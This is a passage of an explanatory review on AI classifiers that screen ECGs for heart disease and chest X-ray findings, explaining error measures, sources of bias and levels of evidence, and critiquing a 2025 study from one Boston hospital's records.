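# AI screening for heart and lung disease from ECGs outside hospital: errors, validation and clinical risks

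## How an ECG classifier works and how its errors are counted

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. It is cheap, takes about ten seconds and is available in almost any clinic, and doctors have long used it to recognise heart attacks and disturbed rhythms. An ECG classifier is a computer model that turns this recording into a score for the presence of a condition. In recent years researchers have built classifiers for weak pumping, an enlarged heart, a narrowed valve and fluid around the lungs. Doctors normally confirm these conditions with an ultrasound scan of the heart (an echocardiogram) or a chest X-ray, both of which need equipment and trained staff. A classifier that worked well enough on the ECG alone could identify the people who should have a scan or X-ray.

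Most of these classifiers were developed using ECGs from hospital patients and hospital machines. Companies and researchers now propose using them in general practices, in homes and on smartwatches, where people are healthier on average and the recordings are poorer. *From wrist to heart* (El-Medany, Birdi and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on wearable and portable ECGs, found the evidence most mature for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The evidence was much more limited for structural heart disease (disease of the heart's muscle, valves or chambers).

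### What the recording contains

Each heartbeat begins as an electrical impulse that spreads through the heart muscle and makes it contract. On the tracing, one beat appears as a small bump (the P wave), a sharp spike (the QRS complex) and a broader bump (the T wave). The P wave comes from the activation of the two upper chambers, the atria. The QRS complex comes from the activation of the two lower chambers, the ventricles, which pump blood out of the heart. The T wave marks the ventricles' electrical recovery before the next beat. Doctors also measure intervals such as the PR interval, which runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex. It normally lasts 0.10 to 0.20 seconds, and a longer one means the impulse is slow to reach the ventricles.

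The shape of the heart affects these waves. According to the Merck Manuals, an enlarged right atrium produces a tall, peaked P wave in some leads, and an enlarged left atrium produces a broad one with two peaks. Classifiers for structural disease rely on such effects, including ones too faint for a doctor to notice. However, Chen, Huang and Hou (2026) point out in *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* that similar changes in the QRS complex and T wave can accompany weak pumping, valve disease and thickened heart muscle. They therefore want classifiers to select people for further tests and leave the diagnosis to those tests.

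A hospital ECG uses ten electrodes to produce twelve leads, which are twelve electrical viewpoints on the same heartbeat. Three of them are simple differences in voltage between the left arm (LA), right arm (RA) and left leg (LL), as *Generation of 12-Lead Electrocardiogram Using Smartwatches in Patients With Cardiac Conditions* (2026) sets out:

- lead I = LA − RA
- lead II = LL − RA
- lead III = LL − LA

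Lead III equals lead II minus lead I, so it adds no information to the other two. The twelve leads overlap because they are all projections of one electrical source. The six limb leads record it in the frontal (vertical) plane, and the six chest leads record it in the horizontal plane.

A watch records far less than a 12-lead ECG. The Apple Watch has one electrode on its back and one on its side dial. The wearer touches the dial with a finger of the opposite hand for 30 seconds, and the watch records lead I by default (*QTc measurement using Apple Watch electrocardiogram in congenital long QT syndrome*, 2026). This lead doesn't measure electrical activity in the horizontal plane. Movement also adds noise at the same frequencies as the heartbeat, which makes it hard to filter out. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Dave, Dave and Moussa, 2026) cites a study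 of patients with unstable coronary disease in which a single lead missed 42% of the events that the researchers were monitoring for. It also describes an attempt to reconstruct the other eleven leads by computer, in which the models' output drifted towards the population average and lost features particular to the patient.

### From old recordings to a score

Tseng, Shelly-Cohen and colleagues (2021) built a typical classifier at the Mayo Clinic in the United States to detect severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. They describe each step in *Spectrum bias in algorithms derived by artificial intelligence*.

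They began by pairing ECGs with a reference test, the test that decides whether the condition is present. This was an ultrasound scan; for the chest conditions in the next section it is an X-ray report. The team found 480,340 adults with both an ECG and a scan between 1989 and 2019, and kept the 258,607 who had a usable pair, with the ECG taken no more than 180 days before the scan. They labelled the stenosis severe if any one of four measurements crossed a limit, such as a valve opening smaller than one square centimetre. They excluded people with pacemakers or earlier heart surgery, and people whose measurements contradicted the doctor's written conclusion. These exclusions make the labels more reliable, but a real clinic will also see such patients. The 180-day window is tolerable for a valve that narrows over years, but would be useless for fluid in the lungs, which can come and go within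 days.

Next the team randomly assigned 50% of the patients to training, 10% to tuning and 40% to the final test. (Engineers call the tuning group the "validation set", which is unrelated to the external validation discussed below.) No patient belonged to more than one group. If the same person's recordings are in both the training and test groups, the classifier looks better than it is. Some studies skip this precaution. *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Electrocardiograms Recorded in Sinus Rhythm* (2026), a review of classifiers for atrial fibrillation, found several studies that used many ECGs per patient without accounting for it.

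For training, each ECG became a grid of 12 leads by 5,000 voltage readings, or ten seconds at 500 readings a second. The model was a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters along the recording and passes the pattern of matches to the next layer. After 62 such layers, it gives a score between 0 and 1. Training repeatedly adjusts the filters a little to reduce the error between the score and the ultrasound label. After each pass through the training group, the team checked the network on the tuning group, and they kept the version that did best.

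To turn a score into a result, someone has to choose a threshold above which the score counts as positive. Tseng and colleagues chose the value that maximised the Youden index (sensitivity + specificity − 1) in the tuning group, which was 0.016. The threshold is so low because only 2.6% of the patients had severe stenosis, and most scores were close to zero. In *AI-augmented ECG for pre-echocardiography triage* (2026), the same rule gave a threshold of 0.27 for a classifier that detects several ultrasound abnormalities at once, with nearly the same error rates. A score of 0.1 would therefore be positive for the first classifier but negative for the second.

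The Youden index also weights sensitivity and specificity equally, so using it means treating a missed percentage of sick people as exactly as bad as the same percentage of healthy people falsely alarmed. A developer can instead set a target sensitivity, such as 95%, and accept the resulting false alarms. Whatever the rule, the developer has to choose the threshold before the final test. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, warn that choosing a threshold after seeing the results makes a test look too accurate, especially in small studies.

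Tseng and colleagues' network takes in the raw waveform, whereas an older kind of classifier works from measurements. Software finds the spike of each beat, measures features such as the width of the QRS complex, the length of the intervals and the variation from beat to beat, and feeds these numbers to a statistical model such as a collection of decision trees. A doctor can check every input against what cardiologists already know, but the model can't use any pattern that nobody thought to measure.

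A network that reads the raw waveform can use any pattern in it, including ones unrelated to the disease. Chen and colleagues list these shortcuts: the patient's age or sex, the make of the machine, its filter settings and the habits of the hospital. If a ward records its sickest patients on a particular machine, the network can learn to recognize that machine's electrical characteristics instead of the illness. Developers often publish heat maps of the parts of the tracing that influenced a score, but El-Medany and colleagues caution that these maps may not show how the network reached the score. Developers have largely accepted these drawbacks. Of the 20 studies that Barboza, Ramirez-Teran and colleagues (2026) gathered in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases*, only one used measured features with a classical model.

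### Counting the errors

Every person in a test falls into one of four groups. True positives have the condition and get an alarm; false negatives have it and get none. True negatives are free of the condition and get no alarm; false positives are free of it and get one anyway. The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags.
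- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears.
- Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are right.
- Negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are right.

Sensitivity and specificity look at the test from the researcher's side, where the truth is already known. A patient with a result in hand wants the predictive values, and these depend heavily on prevalence, the share of the tested group that has the condition:

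PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The numerator is the share of everyone tested who are ill and flagged. The denominator adds the share who are healthy and flagged. An invented test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity shows how prevalence affects the result for 10,000 people, first in a group like a heart clinic's patients, where 20% have the condition, and then in one like the general public, where 1% do.

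| | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 2,000 | 100 |
| True positives | 1,800 | 90 |
| False negatives (missed) | 200 | 10 |
| People without the condition | 8,000 | 9,900 |
| False positives (false alarms) | 800 | 990 |
| True negatives | 7,200 | 8,910 |
| Positive predictive value | 69% | 8% |
| Negative predictive value | 97.3% | 99.9% |

The test is identical in both columns. In the clinic about two alarms in three are right, and among the public one in twelve.

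Real classifiers are usually weaker than this invented one. Barboza and colleagues pooled five studies of heart failure and weak pumping, with 101,875 ECGs, and found a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 79%. At a prevalence of 2%, those figures give a positive predictive value of about 8%. Tseng and colleagues' stenosis classifier had 80% sensitivity and 81% specificity among 102,926 test patients, which works out to roughly 2,100 correct alarms and 19,000 false ones.

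A high negative predictive value can be misleading when a disease is rare. At 1% prevalence, a device that called everyone healthy would be right 99% of the time. *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* (Kim, Gala and colleagues, 2026) describes an example. Researchers tested a Mayo Clinic classifier for weak heart pumping on adults in two Russian cities, where 0.6% had the condition. The negative predictive value was 99.5% and the overall accuracy was 97%, but calling everyone healthy would have scored 99.4% on both measures. The classifier's sensitivity was 26.9%, so it missed nearly three of every four people with the condition.

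The same classifier had an AUROC of 0.82 in Russia, which many papers would present as a good result. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC measures only how well a classifier ranks people, it is convenient for comparing models but does not show how a classifier performs at any particular threshold. The classifier ranked people in Russia fairly well, but the threshold was so high for that population that most people with the condition scored below it.

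AUROC also does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and how often the condition is found. Among people to whom a well-calibrated classifier gives a 10% risk, about 10% have the condition. Halving all of that classifier's scores would leave the AUROC unchanged, because the order of the patients would stay the same, but every predicted risk would be half what it should be. El-Medany and colleagues note that this matters for fairness, because a classifier can rank patients equally well in two groups and still overestimate risk in one of them. A single threshold will then send too many of that group for scans or too few of the other.

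Some alarms counted as false may be early signs of disease. People whom the original Mayo classifier flagged despite a normal scan had about four times the risk of later developing weak pumping as those it had cleared, and 10% of them developed it within five years. Kim and colleagues suggest in their 2026 review that such people may belong in an at-risk group with closer follow-up. The other 90% had no weak pumping after five years, so the idea needs a trial before anyone acts on it.

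### How the choice of patients distorts the figures

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the patients tested as well as the test, though people often treat them as fixed properties of the test. Severe disease is easier to detect than mild disease, so a classifier tested mostly on severe cases will look better than one tested on the full range. This is usually called "spectrum bias". Pavlou and colleagues mention a suggestion that "spectrum effect" is more apt, since the figures are valid for the patients who produced them. The mistake is to apply them to other patients.

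Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a Mayo Clinic ECG model for moderate or severe aortic stenosis on 5,425 patients in Seoul (*External assessment of an artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram for aortic stenosis detection*). The model flagged 512 of the 543 severe cases (94%) and 393 of the 552 moderate ones (71%). The published sensitivity of 83% combines these two groups, which were about equal in size. With three moderate cases for every severe one, the same model's sensitivity would be about 77%. False alarms were also more common near the diagnostic threshold. The model flagged 53% of people with mild stenosis, which the study did not count as disease, compared with 34% of people with none.

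Tseng and colleagues produced the effect deliberately. They trained one network on the full range of patients and another only on patients with severe stenosis or healthy valves, leaving out mild and moderate cases. When tested on these extremes, the second network had an AUROC of 0.91 and a specificity of 84%. On the full range, its AUROC fell to 0.86 and its specificity to 73%, so false alarms rose from 16 to 27 per 100 people without severe stenosis. The network trained on the full range performed no worse when tested only on the extremes. The team called the effect modest, which is fair for the AUROC, but 11 more false alarms per 100 people is a lot for a clinic that has to arrange the follow-up scans.

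Studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately tend to have this problem because they often compare severely ill patients with very healthy people. Pavlou and colleagues cite an analysis of 184 studies in which such designs overstated diagnostic performance about threefold compared with studies that recruited everyone together. The design also lets researchers set the prevalence. The Seoul team chose about four people without the condition for each patient with it, which made the prevalence 20% and the positive predictive value 37%. At the 3.7% prevalence of the original Mayo patients, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 8%.

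Verification bias distorts accuracy figures when a study counts only people who had the reference test, and whether they had it was related to the result of the test being studied. Suppose the invented test is used at 1% prevalence, and all 1,080 people with an alarm get an ultrasound scan but only a tenth of the 8,920 people without an alarm do. The scans confirm 90 true positives but find only one missed case, because the other nine people the test missed were never scanned. Sensitivity then appears to be 99% instead of 90%. Specificity appears to be 47% instead of 90%, because most of the healthy people without an alarm were not scanned and so are not counted.

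Classifiers built from old hospital records have a subtler version of the problem. The doctors who ordered the scans in those records had no AI score, but they knew the patient's symptoms and had often seen the ECG. A person with a diseased heart and an unremarkable ECG was less likely to get a scan, so the data lack many of the cases a classifier would find hardest. *N-terminal Pro-B-Type Natriuretic Peptide (NT-proBNP) Versus Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography* (2026), a review of 11 studies of acute heart failure, rated three at high risk of bias because they included only patients for whom an ultrasound was available. The size of the error is usually unknown, since measuring it would require scanning people whom nobody suspected of disease.

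### Levels of evidence

A claim that a classifier "works" can rest on five quite different kinds of study.

The weakest test is the internal one, on patients from the same institution who were not used in training, such as Tseng and colleagues' final 40%. It can show that the recordings carry information about the disease and that the model has done more than memorise its training patients, but it can't separate signs of disease from effects of the hospital's practices, because both groups were subject to the same practices.

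External validation tests the finished model on patients from an institution or population that its developers did not use. The Seoul study did this and found an AUROC of 0.85, the same as in the original American patients, so the model ranked patients equally well. But at the unchanged threshold, specificity fell from 74% to 65%, and the AUROC alone would not have shown this higher false positive rate. *Artificial intelligence in electrocardiogram interpretation for cardiovascular diagnosis and risk prediction* (2026), a review of 108 studies, found that scores were generally high on standard public datasets and more moderate in external validation.

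Device shift is a change in performance caused by recording the ECG on different hardware. Only a test on the intended device can reveal it, because a new hospital may still use the same kind of machine as the first. Many papers on "single-lead" classifiers include no watch recordings. Instead, the researchers extracted lead I from hospital ECGs of patients lying still. El-Medany and colleagues count such work as proof of concept, and the later section on moving from the hospital ECG to the smartwatch shows how much accuracy can fall. A device test should also count unreadable recordings. Pavlou and colleagues recommend scoring each one as an error, because leaving them out keeps only the easy cases. A result applies only to the hardware and software tested, and an update can change it.

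In a prospective study, researchers fix the model and the threshold before enrolling people as they arrive in the setting where the classifier is meant to be used. If everyone gets the reference test, there is no verification bias, and the predictive values are those a clinic could expect. The researchers can also count the follow-up scans and measure the staff time. The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether screening left patients better off, because ordinary care might have found the same people a month later.

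Testing whether a classifier helps patients takes a randomised trial, which assigns patients or clinics by lot to care with or without it. What the trial can show depends on the outcome it measures. Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, found 31 randomised trials of AI in heart care, with about 1.7 million patients. Twenty-two reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, but that outcome was mostly a step in the process of care, such as the time a scan took. When they pooled the trials of AI-read ECGs, 1.22 times as many patients were diagnosed with heart failure with the AI reading as without it. The confidence interval ran from 0.70 to 2.14, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of nearly a third to a doubling. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (2026) pooled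 trials that looked only for weak pumping on an ultrasound scan, and found that screening detected more cases without many more referrals. The two results are compatible, because weak pumping on a scan and a recorded diagnosis of heart failure are different outcomes. Neither analysis established that patients who had the AI reading live longer or stay out of hospital.

### What the errors do to people

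A false negative, or missed case, can delay treatment. In the Seoul study, Kim and colleagues warn that it could postpone valve replacement for severe aortic stenosis. The 2026 review by Kim and colleagues describes a trial of patients whose stenosis had not yet caused symptoms. A year later, 19.7% of those who had the valve treated early had symptoms of heart failure, compared with 37.9% of the others.

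A miss can also leave someone worse off than if they had not been tested. A person with mild breathlessness who gets a normal reading from a watch may put off seeing a doctor, and the doctor may be slower to order a scan. It is hard to know how often this happens, because follow-up data seldom include people with a normal result.

A false alarm does less harm than a missed case, but false alarms are far more common. The invented example at 1% prevalence has 990 false alarms and 10 missed cases. False alarms cause worry and lead to appointments and scans, and the scans take up places that other patients need. El-Medany and colleagues cite research that linked false atrial fibrillation alerts from watches to a poorer sense of physical well-being and less confidence in managing long-term symptoms, though this link does not prove that the alerts were the cause.

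The most serious harm after an alarm comes from treatment. Doctors commonly treat atrial fibrillation with blood thinners, which prevent strokes but can cause bleeding. In a computer simulation of watch-based screening among people aged 65 and over, which El-Medany and colleagues also cite, strokes fell by 20 to 23 per 100,000 people a year while major bleeds rose by 20 to 44. Many patients would accept that trade-off because a stroke often leaves permanent disability. Someone who takes blood thinners because of a false alarm risks bleeding and gets no protection, so a second test must confirm the alarm before a doctor prescribes them.

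## Cardiomegaly, pleural effusion and edema predicted from hospital ECGs

Doctors usually use chest X-rays to find three common signs of heart trouble. Cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart, which radiologists commonly recognise when the heart's shadow is more than half as wide as the chest. Pleural effusion is fluid in the narrow space between the lung and the chest wall. Pulmonary edema, which X-ray datasets list as "edema", is fluid in the lung tissue. Heart failure can cause all three, because a heart that pumps poorly tends to stretch, and the pressure that builds behind it pushes fluid out of the blood vessels. Each also has other causes. Pneumonia or cancer, for example, may cause an effusion, and *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology* notes that an X-ray can't distinguish one kind of fluid from another.

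An ECG does not directly measure cardiomegaly, pleural effusion or edema. A classifier that predicts them has to rely on their effects on the heart's electrical signal or on something that tends to accompany them, such as old age.

### How fluid and enlargement change the ECG

Air-filled lungs conduct electricity poorly and fluid conducts it well. When fluid collects between the heart and the skin, more of the heart's current flows through it, and the voltage at the electrodes falls. *QRS Voltage Changes in Heart Failure* (Madias, 2010) describes a 53-year-old man with heart failure whose weight rose by 12% as his body retained fluid, while the combined height of his QRS complexes across the twelve leads fell by 36%. The clearest evidence that fluid in the lungs can lower the voltage is that QRS complexes also shrank when doctors washed out patients' lungs with liquid, although nothing had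 happened to the patients' hearts.

Edema can greatly reduce QRS voltage. *Subtle QRS changes are associated with reduced ejection fraction* cites a study of patients with edema throughout the body, who gained 22 kg on average and lost 54% of their total QRS voltage. The voltage rose again in those who later lost the weight.

In theory, an enlarged heart should have the opposite effect and make the QRS complex taller. Blood conducts electricity about ten times as well as heart muscle or lung, so a larger volume of it inside the heart should strengthen the part of the signal that travels outwards through the heart wall. In practice, patients whose heart failure gets worse usually have smaller complexes. Madias attributes this to the fluid in their lungs, limbs and heart muscle, which outweighs the effect of the larger heart. A patient with both an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs could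 therefore have a QRS complex of normal height.

Enlargement can also change the timing of the waves, since a stretched atrium broadens the P wave and a stretched ventricle can broaden the QRS complex. Madias expects fluid in the heart muscle to affect how fast the impulse travels, but says there was no experimental evidence of such a change as heart failure develops.

All of these signs have many other explanations. Low voltage usually means a QRS complex under 5 mm tall in the limb leads or under 10 mm in the chest leads (10 mm represents 1 millivolt). *Ventricular Depolarization Abnormalities and Their Role in Cardiac Risk Stratification* lists obesity, chronic lung disease, fluid in the sac around the heart and several heart muscle diseases among the causes of low voltage. Kordis, in *When the electrocardiogram goes quiet*, calls low voltage a warning sign and advises against using it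 alone as a diagnostic criterion. The studies of fluid and voltage also compare patients with their own earlier recordings. Someone having a first ECG has no such baseline, and normal QRS height varies from person to person.

ECG signs of an enlarged heart have long performed poorly in clinics. Most of the research concerns left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the main pumping chamber. It is not quite the same as cardiomegaly, since a thick-walled heart can look normal in size on a chest X-ray, but it is the nearest condition with good data. *Left ventricular hypertrophy among adults in a population-based cohort in Haiti* (Ogyu, Rouzier and colleagues, 2025) compared three standard voltage rules with ultrasound in 1,040 adults who had high blood pressure or signs of heart disease. Each rule had a sensitivity between 4% and 8%. Even when a positive result on any of the three counted,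 the ECG missed about 350 of the 406 people with a thickened ventricle. A useful ECG rule would be valuable in Haiti, which has 16 cardiologists for 11 million people.

False alarms were the bigger problem in a preventive medicine clinic, where few people had hypertrophy. *CMR ventriculometry for evaluation of ecg hypertrophy criteria* found that 25 of 31 positive ECGs were false positives when checked against heart MRI. Modern classifiers probably do better than these ECG criteria. Barboza and colleagues include one study of hypertrophy in which an AI model had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 84%. *Identifying Heart Failure in ECG Data With Artificial Intelligence* similarly reports that, in ordinary ECG reading, a normal tracing helps to rule out heart failure, but an abnormal one is often not specific enough to diagnose it.

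### A test on one hospital's records

In September 2025, Matejas, Żurawski and colleagues at the University of Oldenburg in Germany tested whether ECG measurements could predict what a radiologist would find on a chest X-ray, in *Predicting Chest Radiograph Findings from Electrocardiograms Using Interpretable Machine Learning*. They used MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised patient records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and paired each X-ray with the nearest ECG from the preceding 24 hours. That window is sensible for fluid, though a doctor who suspects edema may give a drug to remove the fluid before the X-ray.

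The team put 83,953 records in the training group, 4,633 in a tuning group and 4,633 in the test group, with no patient in more than one. The median age was 66. Their model didn't read the tracing itself. It used nine measurements that the ECG database already held:

- the electrical axis, or average direction, of the P wave, the QRS complex and the T wave
- the start and end of the P wave, the start and end of the QRS complex, and the end of the T wave
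- the time between one beat and the next

The team used these nine measurements to calculate intervals such as the PR interval, several ratios, and the differences between the three axes, then added the patient's age and sex. None of the nine is the height of a wave, so the model could not use the fall in QRS voltage, which is the best-documented effect of fluid on the ECG. It had to predict edema and effusion from the timing and direction of the heart's electrical activity, along with age and sex.

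The model was a set of boosted decision trees. Training adds one small tree at a time, and each new tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. Here each tree tested a single condition, such as whether the QRS complex lasted longer than a certain time, and raised or lowered the score accordingly. After 1,000 rounds, the score is a sum of separate effects. Such a model is easy to inspect, but it can't weigh a long P wave differently at age 40 than at age 80. The team trained a separate model for each X-ray finding and removed the inputs that contributed least to that model.

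Some of the results on the test group were as follows.

| X-ray finding | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Osteopenia (thinning bones) | 0.847 |
| Kyphosis (a curved upper spine) | 0.840 |
| Emphysema | 0.817 |
| Support devices | 0.769 |
| Edema | 0.726 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.724 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.704 |
| Pneumonia | 0.565 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.539 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.499 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so the ECG measurements and demographics contain some information about the three heart-related findings but almost none about pneumonia. Sixteen findings had an AUROC above 0.70, out of a total of 45 according to the paper's text or 41 according to its full table.

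The paper's confidence intervals are wrong, or at least don't mean what a reader would assume. The intervals for osteopenia, hernia and tuberculosis exclude their own estimates. For osteopenia, the estimate is 0.847 and the interval is 0.849 to 0.855. The interval for pleural effusion, 0.724 to 0.725, is far too narrow. With 4,633 test records, the standard formula gives a margin of at least 0.014 on either side, however many patients had an effusion. Matejas and colleagues resampled the test group 1,000 times, and dividing the real margin by the square root of 1,000 gives about the printed widths. If that is what happened, the intervals measure the precision of an average over the resamples and are little guide to how the model would do on another group of patients. The true range for effusion is probably about 0.71 to 0.74 or wider, and the small differences between edema, effusion and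 cardiomegaly may be due to chance.

Matejas and colleagues don't report sensitivity or specificity at any threshold, so readers can't tell how many patients the model would miss. They also didn't test the model at a second hospital. Their main text shows calibration only for the five findings with the highest AUROC, which don't include edema, effusion or cardiomegaly. For those five, the predicted risks matched the observed frequencies well, but only after the team adjusted the scores to fit the tuning group from the same hospital. In a population where the findings are much rarer, these predicted risks would be too high.

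### How much of the result is age?

The model's best result was for osteopenia (thinning bones) and its third best was for kyphosis (a curved spine), neither of which is a heart disease. Matejas and colleagues found that age was the strongest predictor of osteopenia and a leading predictor of kyphosis, as expected, since both become more common with age. They also suggest ways bone loss might be linked to the timing of the heartbeat. A simpler explanation is that the heart's conduction also changes with age, so ECG measurements partly reflect how old the patient is.

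Hearts also enlarge and fail more often in old age. Comparing the full model with one trained on age and sex alone would show what the ECG contributes. The paper states that adding demographic variables consistently improved performance, but it doesn't report a model with only those variables, so the 0.724 is hard to interpret.

Half of the Boston patients were between 53 and 78 years old. Assuming a bell curve with that spread, age alone would roughly match the model's AUROC of 0.724 if patients with an effusion were on average 15 years older than the rest. A 10-year gap would give about 0.65, and a 5-year gap about 0.58. A 15-year gap seems unlikely in a group that was already old, so the ECG measurements probably add something, but they may account for much less than the full difference between 0.724 and the 0.5 expected by chance.

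*A Multimodal and Explainable Machine Learning Approach to Diagnosing Multi-Class Ejection Fraction* (2026) shows how to make the comparison for a different target, how strongly the heart pumps. It reports separate results for predictions from ECG features, from patient records and from the two together. For severely weak pumping, the ECG features alone had an AUROC of 0.94 and the records alone 0.87. The ECG features were clearly better, but the records alone were also far above chance (0.5). If only the combined result had been published, a reader might have credited all of it to the ECG.

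Removing age from the inputs wouldn't rule out that the model relies on it, because a network can estimate a person's age from the ECG itself. This may have happened in earlier work involving two of the Oldenburg researchers. Strodthoff, Lopez Alcaraz and Haverkamp (2023), in *Prospects for AI-Enhanced ECG as a Unified Screening Tool*, trained a network on raw ECG waveforms from the same hospital's emergency department, without age or sex, to predict the diagnoses in each patient's discharge record. Its AUROC was 0.804 for disorders of bone density and 0.841 for a missing limb, and it also did well on traffic accidents. Strodthoff and colleagues list age among the factors the network could have used, and they found moderate correlations between age and several diagnoses, including heart failure. A fairer test would check whether the model still ranks patients with an effusion above patients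 of the same age without one.

Severity of illness could act in the same way. The Boston model predicted "support devices" (tubes, lines and pacemakers visible on an X-ray) better than any of the three heart-related findings. A pacemaker changes the ECG directly, but the other devices are mostly a sign that the patient is very ill, and very ill patients tend to have fast heartbeats and fluid in the chest. A model that detects severe illness will therefore score somewhat better on effusions in a hospital, but this advantage would disappear at home, where hardly anyone is that ill.

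### Errors in the X-ray labels

The X-rays belong to a public collection that Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) introduced in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*. The model learned from yes-or-no labels that a related project, CXR-LT, derived from the free text of radiologists' reports.

Mistakes can enter at both steps. Radiologists disagree about faint findings, and a small effusion may not be visible when the patient is lying down. Their reports also often contain phrases such as "possible mild edema" or "effusion cannot be excluded", which have to be labeled yes or no. If a radiologist was looking for a misplaced tube and didn't mention the size of the heart, the label may record a normal heart. Cardiomegaly had an AUROC of 0.704, while "enlarged cardiomediastinum", a widening of the central shadow that includes the heart, had only 0.539.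 That gap may be partly anatomical, since the second label also covers a widened aorta, and may partly reflect which phrase a radiologist prefers.

The effect on the results depends on the kind of error. Errors that have nothing to do with the ECG pull the measured AUROC towards 0.5:

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

Here a is the share of "yes" labels that are right and b is the share of "no" labels that are right. If a is 90% and b is 95%, a measured AUROC of 0.724 would correspond to a true one of about 0.76, so the model would be somewhat better than measured.

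Label errors that are related to the ECG can make a model look more accurate than it is. Staff often X-ray very ill patients in bed with the beam entering from the front, which magnifies the heart's shadow. Some of these patients will be labeled as having cardiomegaly when their hearts are a normal size, and their ECGs are likely to be abnormal for other reasons. A radiologist who reads "known heart failure" on the request form may also be quicker to report edema. A model can learn to predict these mistakes along with the disease. Matejas and colleagues don't measure how often the labels are wrong, which would require a second reading of the images or, for heart size, an ultrasound scan.

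### Raw waveforms and other hospitals

Matejas and colleagues acknowledge that using only nine measurements may have reduced accuracy, and suggest that networks trained on the raw tracing could do better. The earlier waveform study by Strodthoff and colleagues partly supports this, with AUROCs of 0.906 for heart failure and 0.904 for malignant pleural effusion (fluid caused by cancer). Those figures are much higher than 0.724, but they are for predicting discharge diagnoses, which is a different task. Patients diagnosed with malignant effusion have advanced cancer, so they differ from other emergency patients in many ways besides the fluid. Doctors also assign discharge diagnoses at the end of a stay, so some describe problems that began after the ECG. Matejas and colleagues chose X-ray labels partly to avoid this.

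*Fusion or Confusion?*, which is mainly about combining different types of medical data, provides a more direct comparison. Its 2025 experiments include a network that predicted ten X-ray findings from raw ECGs in the same Boston database. The ten include edema and cardiomegaly but not effusion. The network's AUROC was 0.496, no better than guessing. The simpler model of Matejas and colleagues averages 0.636 over the same ten findings.

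This is weaker evidence against the ECG than it seems. There were only 10,345 samples, which is few for a network learning from raw waveforms. *Contrasting with Symile* (2024), which introduced the dataset, explains that the ECG came from the first 24 hours after admission and the X-ray from the following two days. A patient's lungs can fill with fluid or clear in that time. Even with the X-ray itself, the network reached only 0.645, so something about the set-up made the task very hard. *Contrasting with Symile* reports more success on a different task, in which a model used the ECG and blood tests together to pick out a patient's X-ray from several candidates. The model chose correctly 43.5% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, but it is unclear how much the ECG contributed.

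Later waveform studies have tended to pursue other targets. Palanchuk (2026), in *ECG for laboratory values*, a thesis from the Oldenburg group, predicted NT-proBNP, which the heart releases into the blood when its walls are under strain. Doctors use it to judge whether a patient is likely to have heart failure, the most common shared cause of the three X-ray findings. A network that combined the ECG with patient data separated high from low levels with an AUROC of 0.876, but its estimates of the level itself were off by 514 picograms per millilitre on average. That error is larger than the 400 picograms per millilitre that British guidance uses as the threshold for further assessment of suspected heart failure. Palanchuk concludes that the blood test is still necessary.

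Testing at other hospitals has been more limited. Strodthoff and colleagues checked their network on an outside dataset, but only for six disorders of rhythm and conduction, which doctors already diagnose from the ECG. They found no public dataset of emergency ECGs from elsewhere that included the other diagnoses. *ECG-LabWAS* (2026) covers more than one institution and uses a single lead, but it predicts abnormal blood tests rather than X-ray findings. The scores of 0.70 to 0.73 for the X-ray findings therefore still come from the records of one American teaching hospital.

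### What an AUROC of 0.72 would mean in use

Matejas and colleagues propose their model for triage, particularly where X-rays are scarce. Patients often have an ECG before any scan. If the model could identify those most likely to have an effusion, a clinic that relies on one X-ray machine in the next town could send those patients first. The team also suggests that in intensive care, where moving a patient is risky, a prediction could help doctors decide whose X-ray is urgent.

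Using the model to rank patients who will all get an X-ray eventually is reasonable, since even a weak model may be better than order of arrival. The case for using it to decide who gets no X-ray is less convincing. Clinics with little equipment also want X-rays for pneumonia and tuberculosis, for which the model had AUROCs of 0.565 and 0.499. A patient whose ECG suggests no effusion would still need an X-ray to check for those diseases.

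The number of errors depends on the threshold, which the paper doesn't set, so estimating it requires some assumptions. Suppose the scores of people with and without an effusion follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.724. Suppose also that a clinic screens 10,000 people, of whom 1% have an effusion. The 1% is invented but not implausible. In *The diagnostic value of chest X‐ray scanning* (Celik, Surmeli and colleagues, 2023), an AI program found both an enlarged heart and an effusion in 1.8% of 10,100 X-rays of outpatients over 45.

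| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 33% | 90 | 10 | about 6,630 |
| Middle | 66% | 66% | 66 | 34 | about 3,340 |
| High | 33% | 90% | 33 | 67 | 990 |

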